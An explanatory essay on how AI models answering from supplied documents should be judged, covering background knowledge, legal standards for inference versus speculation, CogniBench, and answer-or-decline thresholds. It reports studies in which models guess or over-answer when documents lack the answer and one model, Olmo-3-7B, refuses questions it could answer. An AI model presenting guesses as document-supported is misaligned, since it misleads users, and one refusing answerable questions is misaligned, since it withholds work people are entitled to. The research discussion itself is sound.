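The nightclub sentence points to a weakness in VeriGray's definition. The article identifies the event, but the number of casualties comes entirely from elsewhere. If E contains every fact about the world, E alone entails every true sentence, and so does E ∪ D. A summary of the library notice could mention that Mount Everest is the highest mountain on Earth, and that sentence would be Out-Dependent, just like the one about Nicklaus's six Masters wins.

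NIST's guidelines for its 2011 competition contain the missing condition. The text and the reader's knowledge must together entail the statement, but the knowledge must not entail it alone. In one example, a text about the "receding edge" of a glacier in Alaska supports the statement that ice is melting in the Arctic, given that Alaska is in the Arctic and that glaciers recede because ice melts. In another, the text is a remark that "the problem is man-made", and earlier sentences show that the problem is melting ice in the Antarctic. The remark does not support the statement that ice is melting there, because the reader must already know that to understand it.

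The condition works for VeriGray only if E is small. Wikipedia lists Nicklaus's Masters wins, so if E includes all of Wikipedia, outside knowledge alone entails the summary's sentence, and the condition rejects the case that Out-Dependent was meant for. The check has to use only the outside facts that the inference needs. Here the only one is that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, which by itself implies nothing about Nicklaus.

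Even this leaves a loophole. "If Mill Street opens on Tuesdays, Everest is the highest mountain" is true by the rules of logic, since its second half is true. It does not entail anything about Everest on its own, but combined with the notice it does. To close the loophole, the definition has to limit which facts may come in. A sensible limit is facts that the intended reader already shares and could know without first knowing the conclusion. Nobody would believe the odd sentence about Mill Street unless they already knew about Everest. If K is a set of such facts, the narrower definition is:

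D ⊭ s, K ⊭ s, and K ∪ D ⊨ s

Keeping K small also helps when a document contains mistakes. VeriGray's definitions assume that D and E never contradict each other, but the student's essay that describes Confucius as American breaks that assumption. Combined with everything known about Confucius, the essay would produce a contradiction, and a contradiction entails every statement. With a small K, an error in one part of the essay need not affect the label of a sentence about another part.

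Some good sentences fail the narrower definition. In *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?* (2025), a blog post about RAG systems, Aaron Tay of Singapore Management University gives a model a passage with the Eiffel Tower's height and year of completion and asks where the tower is. "In Paris" is true, and nearly every reader knows it, but it is an outside fact rather than a conclusion drawn from the passage and an outside fact together. Whether the model should give that answer depends on what the request allows.

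*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which tests how well models reason about places from a supplied description, sorts such claims by where they come from and whether they are right. A correct claim from the description is "brief-true" and an incorrect one is "brief-false". A correct claim from outside is "recall", and a false or unverifiable one is "hallucination". These labels fit the Eiffel Tower example well but the green jacket example poorly, because the six Masters wins come partly from the article and partly from outside. Labeling each claim separately is an advantage, though. "The area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit" contains three claims, and if only two had support, a single label for the sentence would not show that.

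### Whose knowledge counts

The narrower definition depends on what the intended reader knows, and people who build datasets have had trouble deciding who that reader is. Zaenen and colleagues found this problem in the examples for an early entailment competition. One example was correct only if the reader knew that BSE (mad cow disease) stands for "bovine spongiform encephalopathy". Another counted as incorrect because it required knowing that "Teen Spirit" is short for the Nirvana song "Smells Like Teen Spirit". Plenty of people know only the second fact, and Zaenen and colleagues asked why a reader should be expected to know only the first.

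Twenty years later the problem was still there. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets for testing automatic fact-checkers. At least 9.1% were ambiguous, and in about a fifth of those the main cause was knowledge that an annotator might not have. In one example, a model accepted a statement by taking "Red Devils" to mean the football club Manchester United. The human annotator had rejected it, apparently without knowing the nickname. Belgium's national team has the same nickname, so an annotator who knew it from there might have read the statement differently again.

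By this count, disputes about background knowledge affected under 2% of all examples, whereas VeriGray labels 9% of sentences Out-Dependent. Seo and colleagues counted cases where the verdict was open to argument, while VeriGray counts every sentence that needs an outside fact, even an undisputed one. Most outside knowledge in summaries may therefore be uncontroversial. The datasets also tend to leave out difficult cases. Bao and colleagues removed sports passages because their annotators did not know the European terms, although the golf article remained in the dataset.

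One solution is to define what counts as common knowledge. The instructions for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims to check against evidence from the web, limit common sense to basic facts that an average English speaker is likely to know. For example, annotators can assume that Canada is a country, but not where it ranks by land area. If they are unsure whether something counts, they must leave it out. They must also write out any common-sense facts, calculations and rounding they used, so that others can see how they reached the verdict.

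The rule is clear, but the average English speaker doesn't represent many actual readers well. A cardiologist who reads that a patient's blood pressure was 160/100 knows that it was high, but the patient may need to be told. Calling the reading high is therefore useful in a summary for the patient but adds nothing to one for the cardiologist. Tay makes a similar point about academic search, where what an expert finds obvious may be new to everyone else.

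The readers who most need an outside fact are the least able to notice if it is wrong. A specialist can catch a mistaken explanation of a technical term but rarely needs the explanation. The common-knowledge test therefore gives a model the most freedom when it writes for specialists, who benefit least from additions. When it writes for outsiders, it needs good grounds for each fact it adds, even if experts would find that fact trivial.

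A system can also err by treating all outside knowledge as equally suspect. Tay gave Google's NotebookLM, a tool that answers from a user's own documents, a sentence stating that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1 January 1959, and asked whether he was born after 2 January 1959. NotebookLM failed to give the obvious answer, while GPT-4o got it right. The missing fact was that nobody takes office before being born, which every reader knows. The test is nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence about today's tools.

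Disagreement among annotators can be informative. Poliak describes a proposal by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) to test models on the whole spread of human judgments instead of a single majority label. For the green jacket, a six-to-four vote would give some idea of how widely people know the custom. The vote would be more useful if the researchers also recorded who voted, since ten golfers and ten people who have never seen the sport would give very different results.

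### Explaining the text and adding to it

The same piece of knowledge can help a reader understand a document or bring in a new subject. NIST's guidelines divide the reader's work into two processes, and background knowledge can play a part in both. The reader first interprets what the writer meant to communicate, which includes working out what "he" and "that crisis" refer to. The reader may then draw conclusions beyond what the writer meant to say.

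An addition explains the text when it tells the reader what something in the text means or refers to. "Nicklaus won the Masters six times" explains the article's mention of six green jackets. "Nicklaus won 18 major championships" is also true and just as familiar to golf fans, but it doesn't explain anything in that sentence. A model that included it in a summary would be attributing a new claim to the article. The remark that many libraries allow online renewal is also a new claim. It may be more useful to the reader than anything in the notice, but it needs its own support.

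Specific facts about the same event are the easiest to mistake for explanation. One of NIST's examples is a report that the trial of the novelist Orhan Pamuk "is expected to start on December 16". Another article in the same collection shows that it did start that day. Under the guidelines, the first report does not support the statement that Pamuk went to court on 16 December. The annotator may use the general knowledge that trial dates often move, but not facts about this trial from another article. A model that has both articles can give the date if it attributes it to the second.

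When it is unclear who will read a model's answer, the model can state the connecting fact, which *AVeriTeC*'s annotators cannot do. "Nicklaus won six green jackets, which go to the winner of the Masters" works for both golf fans and newcomers, and it shows newcomers which fact to look up. Zaenen and colleagues observe that newspapers often use such phrases to separate the news from background that readers may or may not know. They also note that writers use these phrases for material that is supposed to be uncontroversial. Readers are therefore less likely to question a mistake there than in the main part of the sentence, so a model should put a fact there only if it would also state it outright.

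## Telling a likely conclusion from speculation

VeriGray's labels depend on whether the document, alone or combined with outside facts, entails a sentence. Many useful conclusions fail that test. A doctor may suspect pneumonia from a patient's chart, an analyst may forecast next year's sales from this year's accounts, and a historian may work out from a minister's letters why he resigned. All three could be wrong even if everything they read was true. More outside knowledge would not rule out error, because much of what a doctor knows about fevers and coughs, for example, concerns what usually causes them.

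VeriGray's definitions, applied strictly, would class these conclusions as Fabricated, along with the 24-hour book drop that nothing in the library's notice suggests. A model therefore needs another way to tell conclusions that the documents make likely from speculation, which is plausible but which the documents don't give enough reason to believe.

### Conclusions that new evidence can overturn

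If a text entails a statement, adding to the text doesn't change that. But more text can cancel a conclusion that is only likely, as in Korman and colleagues' example of the crash survivors, because a new fact can make a probable statement improbable. Philosophers call such conclusions *defeasible*.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Villaroman* (2016), a judgment about indirect evidence in criminal trials, gives an everyday example. Someone looks out of the window, sees a wet road and concludes that it has been raining. Then they notice that the sidewalks are dry, or hear a noise that could be street-cleaning equipment. Dry sidewalks are evidence against rain, which would have wet them too. The noise is little evidence about the weather, but it suggests another reason the road might be wet, so the wet road is no longer good evidence of rain.

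A model may miss evidence of either kind because it didn't receive the relevant text. In RAG, for example, the retriever may not pick the passage that mentions the dry sidewalks. A conclusion can therefore be a reasonable inference from the supplied documents even if the full collection would overturn it.

### How courts separate inference from speculation

Courts face this problem whenever no witness saw the event in dispute. Someone who walked to the subway in the rain can give *direct evidence* that it rained, while someone who only saw other passengers with wet umbrellas can give *circumstantial evidence*, from which rain can be inferred. *CogniBench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a set of tests for language models, adapted from the legal distinction between inference and speculation.

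The legal rule has two steps. A judge or jury establishes the facts, then draws only conclusions that follow from them reasonably and logically. A conclusion is speculation if nobody established the facts it relies on, or if it does not follow from them. The rule is real, but Tang and colleagues cite it loosely. They credit their definitions to a law dictionary, a guide to New York evidence and a book on criminal law, but much of their wording matches Canadian judgments quoted in Criminal Law Notebook's *Inferences*, including a 2019 Alberta ruling that sets out the two steps.

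A guess can be plausible and still count as speculation, as an American drug case shows. Prosecutors charged a man named Pauling with conspiring to distribute 100 grams of heroin, and both sides agreed that the prosecutors had proved 89. Agents had also found about 600 glassine bags and a digital scale in his apartment, so a larger total was easy to imagine. But the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the trial judge that the evidence for the other 11 grams was insufficient. Devin's Digest's *Good case from the 2d Cir. on permissible inference versus speculation* (2019) quotes the court's explanation that an inference "is not a suspicion or a guess".

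Canadian courts require more than a likely conclusion when the proof of guilt is circumstantial. In *Villaroman*, a repair technician had found illegal images on a man's laptop, and the main question was whether the man knew about them. The Supreme Court of Canada held that guilt must be the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence as a whole. It traced this caution to an English judge, Baron Alderson, who warned in 1838 that the mind may "take a pleasure in adapting circumstances to one another" until they form a connected story. A model that writes the most probable continuation of a text is prone to a similar mistake.

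Tang and colleagues attribute their version of this standard to paragraph 55 of the judgment, but the sentence they quote is not there. The closest wording is in a sample jury instruction that the judges took from an earlier Ontario case, under which guilt must be the only reasonable inference from "the proven facts". That phrase can mislead, because the judges went on to say that the two sides' explanations need different support. Prosecutors cannot use a gap in the evidence to prove part of a crime, but an innocent explanation can arise from such a gap if it is reasonable in light of logic and experience.

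This asymmetry also makes sense for documents, where a model's conclusion needs support in the text but a rival explanation can start from something the text leaves out. The library's notice omits how long staff will need to put the books back, which is a fair reason to doubt that the library will reopen as soon as the builders leave. A rival explanation must still be reasonable, not just possible, so the model need not consider whether the notice is a hoax.

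The Supreme Court of Canada admitted that the line between a likely conclusion and speculation is not always easy to draw. In that case, the trial judge convicted the laptop's owner, but an appeal court acquitted him. The Supreme Court then found the conviction reasonable, while accepting that another judge might have decided differently.

An inference also needs a general belief to connect the facts to the conclusion, and that belief is often missing from the record. In *R v Tsang* (2024), decided with *R v Kruk*, the Supreme Court of Canada restored two men's convictions. An appeal court had overturned the convictions because the trial judges relied on assumptions about how people behave that did not come from the evidence. The Supreme Court refused to treat such assumptions as a legal error in themselves. York University's *R v Kruk* (2024) describes the decision as affirming that judges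 need common-sense reasoning to assess witnesses' credibility. The Criminal Law Notebook page, last reviewed in 2021, still lists the older rule.

The rule that a conclusion must be the only reasonable one applies to findings of guilt, and courts require less for other decisions. A judge can send a case to trial without finding that guilt is the only reasonable inference, as the Supreme Court of Yukon explained in *R v Gillespie* (2006). Alexi's *The law of speculation and drawing inferences from the circumstantial evidence*, citing a securities case, notes that a reviewing court should not overturn a reasonable inference even if a better one was available.

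In *R. v. Lalji* (2026), the Court of Appeal for Ontario applied a threshold it called "modest" to two recordings from a drug courier's phone. Prosecutors only needed evidence capable of supporting a finding that the recordings were genuine. The judges compared the conversations with other messages instead of relying on the files' date stamps alone. In one recording, a speaker promised to set up a group chat with four named members, and a chat with those members appeared the same night. The judges also found it implausible that anyone had the tools to fake the voices in 2015. That possibility would be much harder to dismiss for a recording made in 2026.

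### CogniBench's three tests

Tang and colleagues divide a model's sentences into two types. *Factual statements* restate the supplied text, and annotators label them faithful or invented. *Cognitive statements* go beyond the text by inferring, explaining, evaluating or predicting. Annotators apply three tests in order to each cognitive statement and stop at the first one it fails.

| Test | What it requires | Label if the statement fails | Systems that should pass |
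|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | A person could reasonably believe the statement, even without direct evidence in the text. | Misleading | Virtual characters for entertainment |
| Grounded | The statement follows logically from the text. | Speculative | General assistants, such as the web-browsing system WebGPT |
| Unequivocal | No other reasonable interpretation exists, and the statement is free of subjective bias. | Reliable | AI doctors, judges and traders |

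A statement that passes all three tests receives the label Unequivocal.

In one conversation about an article on a retired American football player, the model remarked that many players find it hard to leave the sport. The annotators called this Speculative because the remark is reasonable but the article does not support it. Another response described a state highway as an "important" route for the communities it serves. They called this Reliable because its source article supports the claim but people may disagree about what is important.

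The annotators were stricter with some statements than with others. One text described a store that admits only people who are over 21 or accompanied by an adult over 25. The response said this policy helps keep underage customers away from the store's products, which are mostly alcoholic, and the annotators labeled that statement Unequivocal. But the rule lets a teenager in with an older companion, and it may not work if staff never check ages. The annotators' stated reason was that the policy *aims* to prevent underage access, which is a weaker claim than the response's.

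They were harder on a response about a college hockey team with eight national titles, which said that the team's success attracts talented players. They labeled it Speculative because the article had no direct evidence that success attracts talent. But that is a common-sense belief about athletes, much like the belief that age limits keep minors out of stores. If a statement counts as Grounded only when the text contains the general belief as well as the facts, the test is stricter than the law it came from and would reject many ordinary inferences.

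### The two remaining library sentences

Sentence (d) was "The library will probably reopen on 21 or 23 March". According to the notice, the library is closed for repairs that should end about Friday 20 March. The missing premise is that it will reopen on its next opening day after the repairs end, either Saturday or Monday. This premise is reasonable, and the words "closed for repairs" give it some support, so (d) passes the first two tests. It fails the third because the builders could overrun or the staff could need a few days to prepare. The best label is Reliable, although an annotator who judged (d) as strictly as the hockey sentence would choose Speculative.

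Saying "probably" also requires evidence. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the repairs finish on time, and a 70% chance that the library then reopens on the next opening day. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so "probably" would be slightly too strong. These numbers are only illustrative, since the notice gives no basis for any. A safer sentence is "The library could reopen as early as 21 March if the work finishes on time and the library opens on Saturdays".

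Sentence (e), "Nothing will be owed if the book comes back after reopening", has weaker support. The book is due during the closure, when the library charges no fines. Sentence (e) also depends on fines not starting once the library reopens, perhaps because it extends the due dates or allows a few days' grace. The notice gives no reason to believe this. It suspends fines "while the library is closed", which suggests that they resume afterward.

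Someone who returns the book on the first morning might reasonably expect to pay nothing, so for that reader the sentence is Speculative. But the sentence sets no time limit, so it also covers someone who returns the book in June, for whom it is Misleading. A model could instead say that the notice suspends fines only during the closure, and suggest asking when they restart.

### How the choice of test changes the hallucination rate

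*CogniBench* contains 2,516 labeled sentences from 179 conversations, in which a user asks a model several questions in a row about a Wikipedia passage. Tang and colleagues used mainly GPT-4 to write the conversations. Two annotators reviewed each sentence, and a third review settled disagreements. Tang and colleagues also used a larger, automatically labeled collection to train a hallucination detector.

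Applying the tests in order, instead of choosing a label directly, raised the annotators' agreement from 91.51% to 96.19% of labels. Queries and corrections fell from 25 to 13 per 500 statements. The agreement figures appear to be simple percentages, so they are not comparable with *FaithBench*'s lower scores, which discount agreement by chance. High agreement also does not show that the labels are right, since the annotators could all have accepted the doubtful verdict about the store.

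The annotators found that 13.9% of factual statements were invented. Among cognitive statements, 62.2% were Speculative and 2.6% were Misleading. Tang and colleagues add the last two figures to get a hallucination rate of 64.8% for cognitive statements, more than four times the rate for factual ones.

That total counts every statement that fails the Grounded test. If only statements that fail the Rational test count as hallucinations, the rate is 2.6%, and cognitive statements appear less prone to hallucination than factual ones. Requiring every statement to be Unequivocal raises the rate above 64.8%, because Reliable statements then fail too.

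The fairer figure to compare with the rate of invented facts is 64.8%, since both rates measure how often a statement lacks support in the text. It is a poor measure of how often readers come away with a false belief, because the remark about retired football players, which is harmless and probably true, counts as much as a baseless medical conclusion. The 2.6% figure is also uncertain. One response described a London Underground station's design as "modern and minimalist", and the annotators called this Misleading because the text did not mention the station's appearance. That would normally be a reason to fail the Grounded test, so the description arguably belongs with the Speculative statements.

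Conclusions became more common as the conversations continued, with cognitive statements rising from 15% of sentences in the first turns to 50% in the last. Speculative and Misleading statements tended to come at the end of a reply, and sometimes at the beginning, where models often add a general remark. In a separate comparison with automatic labels, 60.1% of GPT-4's cognitive statements and 79.9% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's counted as hallucinations. Both models are long out of date, so current models may have quite different rates.

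### Whether a medical system should state only certainties

Tang and colleagues would require an AI doctor to make only unequivocal statements, because its mistakes could kill patients. Suppose a patient's chart records sudden breathlessness, a swollen calf and a recent long flight. A blood clot that has traveled from the leg to the lung would fit all three, but so might pneumonia together with a leg injury. No diagnosis is the only reasonable conclusion, so under this rule the model could not offer one, or even list several as likely. A human doctor would want the clot on such a list, because it can kill quickly and tests can confirm it or rule it out.

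The strict rule has advantages. A patient who reads the answer without a doctor may mistake a possible diagnosis for a confirmed one. A trading system that acts on its own conclusions has no human reader to notice the word "probably". Even a doctor who sees one suggested diagnosis may stop looking for others, which is the danger Baron Alderson described in jurors. Stating likelihoods can also make guesses look well founded, because a model can add "likely" to any sentence or invent a percentage.

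But the justification for the legal standard does not carry over well to medicine. Courts treat convicting an innocent person as an especially serious error, and they can acquit whenever the evidence falls short. A doctor has no equally safe default, since sending the patient home could be the worse choice. Often the doctor first needs to know what to test for, which is closer to deciding whether a case should go to trial than to reaching a verdict. *CogniBench* provides no evidence that the strict rule works in medicine. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that medical use would require expert annotators and more detailed categories of error.

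A model can avoid part of the problem by describing how the evidence bears on a conclusion instead of asserting the conclusion. "The patient has a clot in the lung" claims more than the chart supports. "These findings fit a clot in the lung, and nothing in the chart rules one out" might pass even the strictest test. *CogniBench*'s annotators might still reject "A clot is likely" as subjective, since they treated the word "important" that way.

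It is therefore best to apply the strict rule only to actions a system takes without review and statements it presents as settled. A doctor who can order tests is helped more by hearing the well-supported possibilities and roughly how likely each one is. How likely a possibility must be before the model mentions it depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Naming the steps of an inference

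In 1913 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for finding weak steps in an argument. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (Schum, 1999) explains that the analyst lists the evidence, the conclusion and every step between them, and writes down the general rule that permits each step. *Ancillary evidence*, which is evidence about the strength of other evidence, helps to test whether the rule applies in this case.

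Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane used the method to study the evidence against Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a US court convicted in 1921 of murdering a payroll guard. They examined 395 pieces of evidence and judged 231 to be ancillary. For example, a factory worker named Pelser testified that he had looked out of a window and seen Sacco at the scene. A colleague testified that Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shots began. The colleague's account had no direct bearing on Sacco's guilt, but it weakened the step from "Pelser says he saw Sacco" to "Sacco was there".

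Schum also expresses the strength of Pelser's testimony as a ratio, which measures how much more probable the testimony would be if Sacco was the killer than if he was not. Since the killer must have been at the scene, the formula simplifies to:

L = h / (q(h − f) + f)

Here h is the probability that Pelser would report seeing Sacco if Sacco was there, f is the probability that he would report it if Sacco was not, and q is the probability that Sacco was there if he was not the killer. With illustrative values of h = 0.8, f = 0.1 and q = 0.2, L is about 3.3, so the testimony gives moderate support for Sacco's guilt. But if Pelser was under the workbench and would have told the same story whether or not Sacco was there, then h equals f, L is 1, and the testimony is not evidence either way.

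Most documents give no basis for numbers like these, and a model should not make them up. It can still check a conclusion in words:

1. *Name the premises.* Identify the statements in the documents that the conclusion relies on, and count articles that repeat the same press release as one source.
2. *Name the rule that links them to the conclusion.* If there is no rule that the intended reader would accept, the conclusion is speculation.
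3. *Look for rival explanations*, including any that arise from what the documents leave out.
4. *State what would overturn the conclusion*, so that the reader knows what to check.

Wigmore designed his method for lawyers, so its usefulness to them does not show that language models would make better inferences by following its steps. A model could also list steps that had little to do with how it reached its answer, though a reader could still check them.

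Suppose a user supplies some emails and asks why a company dropped a supplier. The emails show that the supplier raised its prices by 30% on 4 May and that the company gave notice on 6 May. Price is a likely reason, because companies often leave suppliers that raise prices sharply. But the company might already have decided to leave, or been unhappy with the quality of the goods. An April email about ending the contract, for example, would undermine the conclusion. The model could answer: "The emails don't give a reason. The company gave notice two days after a 30% price rise, so price is a likely reason, unless it had already decided to leave."

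## Deciding whether to answer, answer in part or decline

Whether a model should give a conclusion depends on how likely the conclusion is to be right, given the documents, and on what the reader gains or loses if it is right or wrong. In the example of the dropped supplier, a model could tell a curious employee that price was a likely reason, because a mistake would do little harm. If the employee planned to state the reason in a lawsuit, the same emails might not be enough evidence.

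### A rule for answering or declining

Suppose a right answer is worth b to the reader, a wrong one costs c, and declining is worth a. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then giving it is worth, on average:

pb − (1 − p)c

The model should answer when this is greater than a. Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p > (a + c) / (b + c)

With b = 1, c = 3 and a = 0, a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining neither helps nor hurts. The threshold is then 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If c is only 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3, and even an answer that is probably wrong can be worth giving. For example, a wrong search term does little harm, because the reader can try it and move on.

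A model can also answer but warn the reader that the answer may be wrong. A flagged answer is a little less useful than a plain one when right, because the reader may stop to check it, but it does less harm when wrong. Suppose its value is 0.8 if right and −1 if wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average value of flagging it is 1.8p − 1, compared with 4p − 3 for a plain answer and 0 for declining.

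| Chance of being right | Decline | Flagged answer | Plain answer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | −0.28 | −1.40 | Decline |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.26 | −0.20 | Flag |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 | State plainly |

The flagged answer becomes better than declining at about 0.56, and the plain answer becomes better than the flagged one at about 0.91. Flagging therefore lets the model give answers between 0.56 and 0.75 that it would otherwise withhold.

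These values are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how well the flag protects the reader. If readers tend to ignore warnings, a flagged mistake may do nearly as much harm as an unflagged one. If the penalty for a flagged mistake is 2.4 or more, flagging is never the best choice, and the model should either state an answer plainly or decline.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply a version of this rule while a model is still working out its answer. They give a right answer a value of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the threshold is the value of declining. A small added network uses the model's internal activity at each step to estimate the chance that the answer will be right, and the model stops if the estimate falls below that threshold. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When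 it declined 90% of the problems under this rule, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for simpler ways of choosing when to decline. Phi-3 is a small, old model, and the problems came without documents. But an answer from documents can also fail partway, for instance when a model starts adding up quarterly sales and finds only three quarters.

Applying the rule to documents also requires deciding what counts as a correct answer. If the user has said to answer only from a passage, p is the chance that the passage supports the answer. If the user just wants to know the truth, p is the chance that the answer is true. These two probabilities can be very different, as they were for the passage about the Eiffel Tower.

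### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". In the rule above, a and c are then both zero, so the threshold is zero and any chance of being right justifies a guess. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, reviewed ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Supplying documents does not remove the incentive, because a guess still scores at least as well as declining when a search finds nothing useful.

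They propose that each question state a confidence target, t. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With these values, the rule gives a threshold of exactly t. A mistake loses 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At 0.75 the formula gives 3, the penalty in the example above, but the paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.

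Without a stated target, a model has to guess how heavily a mistake will be penalized, and no single level of caution suits every penalty. When the target is stated, testers can ask the same questions at several targets and see whether the model declines more often as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would do so. They accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a mistake does, but consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and the user. The developer of a single product can judge that harm more easily. A library, for example, could reasonably set a low target for questions about book recommendations and a high one for questions about fines.

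Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly, compared with 92% for its predecessor. The models were given no documents in these tests.

### Whether the documents contain enough

A model's chance of answering correctly from documents depends heavily on whether they contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context. "Plausible" here means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so a document that gives the wrong birthplace can still be sufficient.

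A system can check sufficiency before trying to answer, because the check needs only the question and the documents. A check for entailment also needs an answer to compare with the text. In one of Joren and colleagues' examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the document says that Ali lives in Paris. They call the document insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. This standard is stricter than NIST's guidelines, under which ordinary background knowledge is enough to place Paris in France.

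A language model can apply the definition fairly well. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 93% right on 115 difficult examples that people had labeled. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from three standard datasets. One was Musique, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The dataset includes passages that are supposed to answer its questions, but Gemini classified them as insufficient for 55.4% of the sample.

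When the documents were insufficient, the models tested often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, but they also answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from pretraining explains most of the correct answers, but some were lucky guesses at yes/no questions, and others combined the documents with a little outside knowledge. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the documents, this is a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse. The model had only to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, and declining would have withheld a good inference.

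Models declined fewer questions when they were given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them. The share fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context, useful or not, may make a model more confident, which may explain part of the drop. But the documents did answer many of the questions, so users would also hope for a large drop. The models' wrong answers are better evidence of overconfidence.

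Sufficiency is therefore useful evidence about p, but it cannot replace p in the rule. Joren and colleagues tested this with a simple statistical model that predicted errors from whether the documents were sufficient and how confident the language model was in its answer. The system declined when the predicted risk was too high. In the best case, with Google's Gemma 27B on one dataset, this raised accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. It did not help the same model on Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time. These language models are all out of date, so the size of the gain matters less than the finding that sufficiency can add information that the model's confidence lacks.

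### The same question with and without the evidence

Many tests use one set of questions to measure answering and another to measure declining. A model can then do well by learning which kinds of question tend to be unanswerable, without checking the documents. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark PFaithBench, which avoids this problem by asking every question twice, once with documents that contain the answer and once with nearly identical documents that don't.

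One question is what year Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient passage mentions "compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The altered passage is the same except that it leaves out the state and the year. For questions that require several facts, Zhang and colleagues replaced one of the necessary passages with an irrelevant one. For the other questions, they had a language model rewrite the text, and two postgraduate students checked the results and rejected more than a fifth of them. The finished benchmark has 3,344 pairs, about a quarter of which use counterfactual documents.

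The instructions told every model to use only the documents and to write "I don't know" if they were insufficient. A judge model then labeled each response as right, wrong or "I don't know". Writing y⁺ for the response to the sufficient documents and y⁻ for the response to the insufficient ones, the two main faults are:

- *Over-answering*: the probability that y⁻ is an answer, right or wrong.
- *Over-abstention*: the probability that y⁺ is "I don't know".

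A true answer from memory counts as over-answering, because the instructions ruled it out.

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 open models, which anyone can download. The total counts 12 models twice, once with "thinking" on, meaning the model reasons at length before answering, and once with it off. By their count, 35 of the 39 leaned toward over-answering, although their published averages show 34. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B answered 56.6% of the questions with insufficient documents when thinking was on and 27.9% when it was off. Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, instead declined too often, refusing 48.4% of the questions it had sufficient documents to answer.

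Thinking increased over-answering in 10 of the 12 models tested both ways. For Qwen3.6-27B, it also raised the share of right answers when the documents were sufficient, but only from 78.5% to 81.4%. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-9B, whose over-answering fell from 32.1% to 17.3% with thinking on. In that mode, it got both halves of a pair right 64.4% of the time, the best result of all. The benchmark does not show why it differed from related models.

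Memory explains some of the over-answering. Every model sometimes gave the expected answer when the documents lacked it, and within most families the larger models did so more often. In each family, these answers made up well under half of the over-answering. The measure misses some use of memory, because a true answer from memory counts as wrong in the counterfactual part of the test, but many of the unsupported answers were probably still mistakes or inventions. A larger model that knows more may give fewer false answers and still over-answer as often.

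The table below applies the decision rule to show how much these faults matter. It gives average scores per 100 questions, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' averages, if half the questions have sufficient documents. A right answer to a question with sufficient documents earns 1, declining earns 0, and any other answer counts as a mistake.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Score if a mistake costs 3 | Score if a mistake costs 0.5 |
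|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 17.3% | 8.6% | −6 | 32 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | −20 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking off | 27.9% | 6.4% | −25 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking on | 56.6% | 2.1% | −69 | 22 |

If mistakes do serious harm, the overcautious Olmo-3-7B does better than Qwen3.6-27B in either mode, though a model that declined every question would beat all four. Olmo-3-7B comes last if mistakes do little harm. Neither the total number of errors nor the benchmark's strictest measure, the share of pairs with both halves right, reveals this difference. Olmo-3-7B scores 32.4% on the strictest measure, almost the same as the 33.8% for Qwen3.6-27B with thinking on.

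PFaithBench's three outcomes include no separate category for an answer such as "The document does not say, but generally...". Under the judge's instructions, a concrete answer after a disclaimer still counts as an answer. A model that openly separates its own knowledge from the document therefore gets the same label as one that presents a guess as the document's contents. That is defensible for a test of strict obedience, since the models were told not to guess, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how models behave when the user has allowed outside knowledge. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their scheme of right, wrong and "I don't know", noting that models can also hedge, omit details or ask questions.

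### Reasoning models that identify a gap and still answer

The earlier *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, including by giving caveats or answering only part of the question. "The notice gives no reopening date, but the repairs should end about 20 March" would probably count as an abstention under this definition. A PFaithBench judge could treat the same sentence as an answer, so abstention rates from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

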